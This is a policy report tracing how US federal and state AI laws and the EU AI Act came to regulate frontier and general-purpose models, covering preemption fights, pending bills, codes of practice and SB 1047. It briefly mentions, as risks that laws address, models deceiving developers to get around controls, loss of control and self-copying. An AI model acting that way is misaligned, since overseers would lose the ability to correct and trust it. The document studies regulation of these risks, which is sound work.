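The administration was also trying to stop states from regulating AI where Congress had not. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

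Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, without going through Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement on state laws that supposedly require AI to be deceptive.

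None of this could repeal a state law directly. The order's effect depended on courts and agencies, and on how much states feared losing money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 other states and the District of Columbia raised separate objections. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

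The order threatened both anti-discrimination laws and frontier laws. Trump's example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might make AI models produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the proposed disclosure standard would have competed with frontier laws such as California's SB 53.

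Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws shifted towards frontier laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their civil rights, labour and privacy laws. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on publishing summaries of training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content.

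The two sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. It names the three states' frontier laws as the target and says the bill explicitly protects state rules on the use of AI. So the 2025 moratorium threatened a law like Colorado's much more than the 2026 frontier bill did.

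Preemption had opponents in both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In November Trahan published a plan to override only state laws that were less protective than the federal one. By 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three most substantial frontier bills in Congress would have displaced stricter state laws.

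### Did safety bills endanger other AI rules?

Some critics think that ambitious safety bills such as SB 1047 provoked a backlash that put every other AI rule at risk. The timing fits, since companies fought SB 1047 in 2024 and Republicans proposed the following year to suspend most state AI laws, including ones unrelated to catastrophic risk. Companies that disliked frontier rules had an obvious reason to support a general suspension of state AI laws.

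The federal moratorium on state AI laws would very probably have had supporters even if nobody had written a bill about catastrophic risk, because rules against discrimination had drawn opposition of their own. The 2024 Republican platform claimed that Biden's executive order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and Trump later signed an order against "woke AI". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI discrimination law in 2024, came to support a federal moratorium. Trump also chose Colorado as an example, which would be odd if fear of SB 1047 had driven the whole campaign.

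Safety organisations also objected to the federal proposals, so they were not simply trading away other people's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected to the preemption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *ARI's FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

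There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that fear of a dangerous model helped preemption win a Democratic sponsor. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Her draft would have overridden two California transparency laws that were not about catastrophe. It never became law, though, and Trahan later changed her position on stricter state rules. Safety concerns made a bargain over state laws more attractive for a few months, a much smaller effect than endangering AI regulation in general.

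### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding.

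The accord isn't legally binding. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards. No statute penalizes a company that breaks its promise, and the accord gives the public no right to sue. The White House has still tried to put it into practice. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company might comply because it remembers what happened to Anthropic in June, but in that case the accord depends on the president's willingness to use other powers, and a later president could ignore the accord.

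### Bills before Congress

Several bills would turn such promises into legal duties. At the start of December 2026, two of the main ones had sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had drafted the SAFE AI Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act also began with sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act without Republican support.

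The July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed two kinds of outside review. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would need an annual audit if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is a difficult judgment to leave to a private firm that the developer pays. The bill's sponsors seem to have recognised the danger, because they also asked Congress's auditors to report every year on whether these firms remained independent of the industry.

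**Incident reports.** Under the same bill, developers would report stolen models, loss of control and models that deceived their developers to get around controls to the Commerce Department. Trahan's revision would expand reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, reports would go to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Lieu and Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might not have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

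The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on evaluation before deployment. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, consider this the strongest of the bills but criticise the 18-month delay before most provisions would take effect. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, much as Altman had suggested in 2023, and private verification organisations would do the assessments. The revised FRONTIER Act includes evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

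All four bills would let the government stop a dangerous model. The original FRONTIER Act had the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full written finding. Renewing the order would require a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would have prevented some of the improvisation of June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

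Anthropic has proposed a weaker power in its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. This would protect developers from political retaliation, a protection Anthropic has particular reason to want, but a judge might act too slowly in an emergency. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

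None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The original FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Homeland Security Committee, while the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December on a combined package, and Lieu wanted his bill passed before the current Congress ended. Any bill that fails to pass by early January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

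80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that treats AI as a leading global risk, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which it considers hard at present levels of concern. It therefore suggests starting with measures that already appeal to both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and perhaps requiring kill switches, or attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. In 2025, Republicans tried to attach a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it 99–1. A provision to regulate AI federally might do better.

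## How did the EU AI Act come to regulate general-purpose models?

European governments were arguing about general-purpose AI a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm about AI in 2023 did not bring the subject into the EU AI Act. The alarm did affect the Act's final requirements, especially the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which negotiators developed in the last three months of negotiation.

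An EU law normally begins as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected Parliament each settle on their own version. All three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Comparing the versions of the AI Act shows when each idea entered the text and, less reliably, who pushed for it.

### The argument before ChatGPT

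The Commission based its 2021 proposal on product-safety law, which suits products like toasters and toys because the manufacturer knows what they will be used for. A language model has no single purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a firm that turns another company's model into a commercial product. Under the proposal, that firm would have borne all the duties, and the model's developer none. The firm would also have risked large fines for flaws in training data it could not inspect.

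Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wanted to write this gap into the law. Its text stated that putting a general-purpose system on the market should not in itself trigger any requirement, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a log of the negotiations. In an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Lilian Edwards argued that this excused Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although only they had the power to test and modify their models. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, also wanted the Act to cover these systems by default, arguing that software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws.

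France took over the Council presidency next and reversed the Slovenian approach. In May 2022, national officials discussed a French text that defined general-purpose systems and included open-source ones, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports. If other companies might use a system for high-risk purposes, its developer would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements and help those companies comply. France justified this as fairness between companies, and the passages Open Future quotes do not mention catastrophe.

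The Czech presidency, which followed the French one, proposed a compromise in September 2022. High-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI in principle, but the Commission would decide later how to apply them. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) cites the need for consultation, an impact assessment and attention to technical feasibility. The Commission would have had to decide within a year and a half of the Act taking effect, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

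Software companies and the American government still objected. Ten European industry associations said that including general-purpose AI departed from the Act's original purpose and would harm open-source development. In response to the Czech text, the American government argued that developers often can't see how customers use their systems, so they would be unable to carry out some risk-management duties.

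The Council adopted the Czech compromise on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT did not influence the wording on general-purpose AI, which dated from September. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the postponement to pressure from large technology companies in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). Those companies got much of what they wanted, but governments that knew little about the technology also had their own reasons to wait.

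Safety advocates and rights groups were allies at this stage. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter with ten civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now. They argued that a handful of rich companies made general-purpose AI systems, and that a flaw in one system would reappear in the hundreds of products built on it. This argument applies equally to a model that discriminates and one that helps to make a weapon, so it is hard to tell from the letter which danger its signatories feared most.

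### Parliament's response to ChatGPT

Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, left general-purpose AI out of their first draft report in 2022. In March 2023, they proposed treating any system that could write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, complained that this would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

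Lobbying increased sharply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 67 meetings about AI between members of Parliament and outside groups that month, the most of any month in its data. Members registered 277 such meetings in 2023 up to mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies or trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate applications, not the underlying technology, and OpenAI had made the same request before ChatGPT came out.

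Researchers who study the harms of existing AI took the opposite position. The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and others published a brief that more than 50 others signed. They wanted regulation to start when developers choose their data and design the model. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a few months later because they feared pathogens and loss of control, but the AI Now brief's argument didn't depend on either.

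Parliament dropped the automatic high-risk label, but in June 2023 it adopted a new Article 28b for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It is a mixture of several groups' concerns. According to the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted, every developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with help from independent experts;
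- examine training data for bias;
- make the model predictable, secure and "corrigible";
- measure and limit its use of energy;
- give the companies building on the model enough information to meet their own duties;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

"Corrigible" is the word in this list that most suggests the influence of AI safety research, which uses it to describe a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Otherwise, Article 28b looks more like the work of people worried about discrimination, the environment and copyright, since it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. Even so, Sarah Chander of EDRi thought the article covered less than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems.

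Parliament also tried to protect the firms that build on other companies' models. Suppose a European company used GPT-4 to make a program for sorting job applications, and a city bought it. OpenAI would have had to document GPT-4, the European company would have been responsible for the program, and the city would have had to assess its effect on applicants' rights. Parliament also proposed to cancel unfair contract terms that large suppliers imposed on small firms.

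However, Article 28b would have imposed the same duties on a start-up's model as on OpenAI's. *A law for foundation models* warned that this would entrench the leading companies, because they could most easily afford to comply. Out of this concern for competition, it made an early case for a special tier by suggesting that Article 28b cover only "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would designate much as it designates the largest online platforms. Possible criteria included a model's training computation, capabilities and number of users. The paper took catastrophic risks seriously, but it judged the Act a poor tool against a rogue superhuman system and preferred an international response.

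### The trilogues and the revolt of November 2023

Safety advocates and rights groups were still allied during the trilogues. Under Article 4c of the Council's text, a developer could avoid its duties by declaring that customers must not use its system for high-risk purposes. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted lawmakers to remove this loophole and set up an AI Office that would talk to developers before major releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) also criticized the loophole and called for outside researchers to have access to models.

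Companies concentrated on narrowing Parliament's text. In September, Microsoft (2023) asked that developers be required to address only "identified risks" instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, arguing that developers can't foresee every use a customer will find for a model. This is true, but the change would have favoured developers who did not look for risks, because they would have had fewer identified risks to address. Microsoft also wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Google and Meta joined it in opposing the copyright and environmental rules, and Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

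The two-tier structure emerged in October. At a trilogue early that month, the Commission suggested basic good practice for all foundation models and further duties, possibly including outside audits, for those with a significant impact. Negotiators then discussed a top tier of models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, had used similar reasoning. Corporate Europe Observatory found, in documents that Microsoft and Google had sent to governments, that Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models, while Google wanted to reject the top tier altogether.

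The talks broke down on 9 November. France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised about $500 million, and France had Mistral, which had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prevent Europe from developing its own language models. He had also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the rules.

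The chairman of Airbus also helped organise that letter, so not all firms that mainly used AI wanted stricter rules for developers. Both sides claimed to speak for such firms. Supporters of Article 28b said it would spare these firms responsibility for other companies' mistakes, while the letter's organisers predicted high costs for businesses that developed or used foundation models.

France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Microsoft had been making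 the same argument since March. But the French and German governments had their own reasons, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risks, mobilised the press and the public against the proposed exemption. It described foundation models as dangerous and unpredictable, and warned that small firms would end up liable for the models' faults. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among ControlAI's achievements. The campaign may have helped, but Parliament's negotiators had already shown that they would rather break off talks than give up the rules. Leicht thinks the fight hurt safety advocates. They had mainly wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, but to save that coverage they had to defend the whole bill beside a broad coalition whose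 other demands annoyed industry and the political right.

### The compromise of December 2023

The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, and the rest of the Act two days later. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", and the duties are binding and backed by fines. But Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks. The final Act requires this only of developers of models with systemic risk, and they don't have to involve outside experts. The three governments also got a code, but it helps companies comply with the binding duties rather than replacing them. The Act exempts open-source developers from most of the basic rules. France held out over the copyright provision and the computation threshold before giving way, and Parliament approved the Act in March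 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

ChatGPT's release best explains why the Act itself contains these duties instead of leaving them to the Commission, as the Council had planned in 2022. It made it hard for politicians to postpone dealing with general-purpose AI. The first tier of duties owes more to rights groups, copyright holders and the needs of firms that build on others' models. Those groups had been asking for documentation and shared responsibility since before ChatGPT, and the Act would probably contain something like the first tier even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

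Safety concerns had more influence on the second tier. Recital 110, in the final Act's explanatory introduction, lists dangers that systemic risk may involve, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, failures of human control and models that copy themselves. Neither the Council's summary of its 2022 position nor Parliament's Article 28b had mentioned these dangers, and their late addition is strong evidence of influence. However, the recital also lists discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, and recitals do not create duties by themselves.

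The warnings could have reached the negotiators by several routes. Safety organisations lobbied them directly, and the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order both came during the trilogues. CSIS reports that the order's computation threshold became a benchmark for the European negotiators, who then chose a lower threshold. It also finds that the influence of safety concerns had limits, since even the strictest European legislators never considered compulsory shutdown powers or duties for companies that supply computing power, both of which California's SB 1047 later included.

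### The two tiers of duties

Gstrein and colleagues note that the final Act drops Parliament's term "foundation model" and uses only "general-purpose AI". Articles 51 to 55 set out the duties of providers, the Act's term for the companies that develop these models.

Under Article 53, every provider has four duties. It must keep technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who refuse to let developers train on their work. Finally, it must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative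 there, with the same exemption for open-source models.

Article 51 places a model in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations, a disputed threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of business users. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

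Providers in the upper tier have four more duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and cyberattack.

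The first tier matters more to the company that builds a hiring program on someone else's model, because it gives the company a right, absent from the 2021 proposal, to information about the model. The second tier is meant for dangers that the company could neither detect nor fix, such as a model that helps users break into computer networks.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how safe a model must be. The legislators left those details to a Code of Practice because the technology was new and changing quickly. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had publicly supported SB 1047, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European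 Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a Safety and Security chapter for those whose models pose systemic risk. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and then applies it to each model. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

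The final chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive large numbers of people. The first three come directly from the debate about catastrophic AI. Harmful manipulation is a broader category, because it could also include interference in elections.

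One of the main disputes was over outside evaluation. Companies argued that the Code shouldn't require it when the Act does not. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", CSIS reports. The final text requires independent evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or the company can't find qualified experts. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health, fundamental rights or property.

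The first two drafts of the Act's voluntary code put large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, beside weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. Rights groups objected that the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that companies would ignore a risk if they were free to do so. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, protested that a voluntary code was being used to rewrite what they had agreed.

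The Act's definition of systemic risk also supports the drafters. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old program can reject job applicants because of their sex, so discrimination doesn't obviously qualify, whereas expert help with a biological weapon probably does. Other parts of the Act already deal with hiring and credit, and other EU laws prohibit much discrimination. But a single model may now influence decisions in thousands of companies at once. A bias in that model could do harm on a larger scale than any earlier hiring program could, and each company might see only a small part of the pattern.

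The final version restored some of the protection. Companies must consider a wider set of possible risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society, and decide which are systemic for their model. So they can't ignore discrimination, but they have much more freedom to conclude that it falls outside the chapter than they do with cyberattacks. The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act endorsed this version.

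The narrower list has two plausible explanations. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there. Corporate Europe Observatory instead blames the companies. Its *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Both explanations could be true, because people who fear catastrophe may want companies to concentrate on a few extreme risks, and companies generally prefer a shorter list. Leading safety researchers and companies disagreed about outside evaluation, and the researchers got most of what they wanted. Rights groups had no equally strong ally on discrimination, which may be why they lost more.

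By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after their governments had tried to keep general-purpose models out of the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

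### The Omnibus of 2026

The EU then postponed the rules for high-risk uses, while the rules for general-purpose models took effect. Duties for providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Duties for high-risk uses were also due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. For about 16 months, the EU can therefore enforce its rules on general-purpose models, including any that might help to make a weapon, before most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

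Late technical standards are a large part of the explanation. The high-risk rules rely on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to define what counts as good data or adequate human oversight. The two bodies needed up to three years for this work and fell behind schedule. Without standards, a company could know that it needed "appropriate" accuracy but not how to prove it had achieved it. The rules for general-purpose models relied instead on the Code of Practice, which its drafters finished eight months after publishing the first draft.

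Industry pressure also mattered. In its May 2026 announcement, reprinted as *AI*, the Council of the EU presented the deal as a way to reduce companies' recurring administrative costs. In the amended law's preamble, the Council cites consultations with stakeholders as a reason for further measures, while promising the same level of protection. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl trace the Commission's wider package of digital reforms to demands from large technology companies. Uber had already complained in 2023 that the Act treated all AI used in employment as high-risk.

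But companies had attacked both sets of rules, so their pressure can't easily explain why only one was delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. They got a delay only for high-risk uses, where missing standards gave the Commission a practical reason to agree. The Code for general-purpose models was nearly ready, and most leading developers soon signed it.

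Little evidence suggests that safety advocates sought the delay. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 cannot explain the original choice either, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus the previous November. Safety concerns probably contributed indirectly. They had helped create a separate set of rules with its own code and supervisor, and people who cared about those rules worked hard to finish the Code on time. The high-risk rules were easier to postpone because they covered far more companies and depended on a slower process.

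The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. These harms are already common, so the Omnibus did not simply trade protection against present-day harms for protection against catastrophic ones. The ban had an advantage over the high-risk rules because companies did not need a new technical standard to understand it.

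## How did American states arrive at disclosure laws for frontier developers?

California's legislature first tried to make developers responsible for keeping their most powerful models reasonably safe. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. Legislators in California and New York had dropped most of the provisions that would have let someone other than the developer judge whether a model was safe. Illinois has restored one, the annual outside audit.

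### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very expensive models. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Someone who retrained a covered model could also become responsible for the result, but only if they spent more than $10 million on the retraining. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, except for inflation, so a model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

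The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

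Many of the duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut a model down. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it internally, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

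From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, have a senior executive sign an annual statement about the remaining risks, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Safety incidents included events that only raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

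The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop what it was doing. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would have pressured careless developers to keep up with careful ones, even though the bill prescribed no particular test.

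### The amendments and the dispute

The bill that reached Newsom was milder than the version the Assembly considered in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a new Frontier Model Division that would have accredited auditors, collected fees and advised the attorney general on possible violations. In August Senator Wiener removed the division and gave its most important jobs to an existing state agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener also limited penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, and dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. Calvin was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text matches his account.

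Critics had pointed to perjury as a sign that the bill was too harsh. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* recounts that some accused the state of wanting to jail developers for doing AI research. Another amendment probably mattered more than the one on perjury. The bill originally required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, and Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings judges that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally predictable.

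Some changes strengthened the bill. The August amendments required developers to publish their protocols, with redactions, and introduced binding rules for auditors. The final bill also moved the first outside audits from 2028 to 2026, though an auditor no longer had to certify a model before its release.

Anthropic (2024) had proposed many of the amendments and thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version. It told Newsom that the benefits now probably outweighed the drawbacks, but it was not certain. Other companies were more hostile. ThePrint reports that Meta thought the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, while OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. In a letter published by House Science Committee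 Democrats (2024), members of Congress from Newsom's own party also opposed the bill, acknowledging the August amendments but still seeing substantial problems with its basic design.

The argument about duplication became much less convincing after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The complaint about uncertainty was stronger, because there was no agreed method for deciding how much risk of mass casualties is unreasonable. A developer might have learned only in court that it had released a model too soon.

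The Assembly committee replied that the bill required only the "bare minimum". It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, did not require a licence, and called for risk assessments similar to procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The committee also quoted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Their warning is a good reason to make voluntary promises binding. But the committee rather understated how far the bill went, because the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have applied to every covered developer, regardless of what the developer had promised.

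### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) began with the industry's importance to the state, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made three objections to SB 1047:

- By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
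- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing risks to national security. He also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days.

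His first objection, that small models can be dangerous too, supports widening the law more than rejecting it, since it does not show that large models should be exempt. His second is the familiar argument for regulating uses, which is stronger when the concern is discrimination than when it is weapons.

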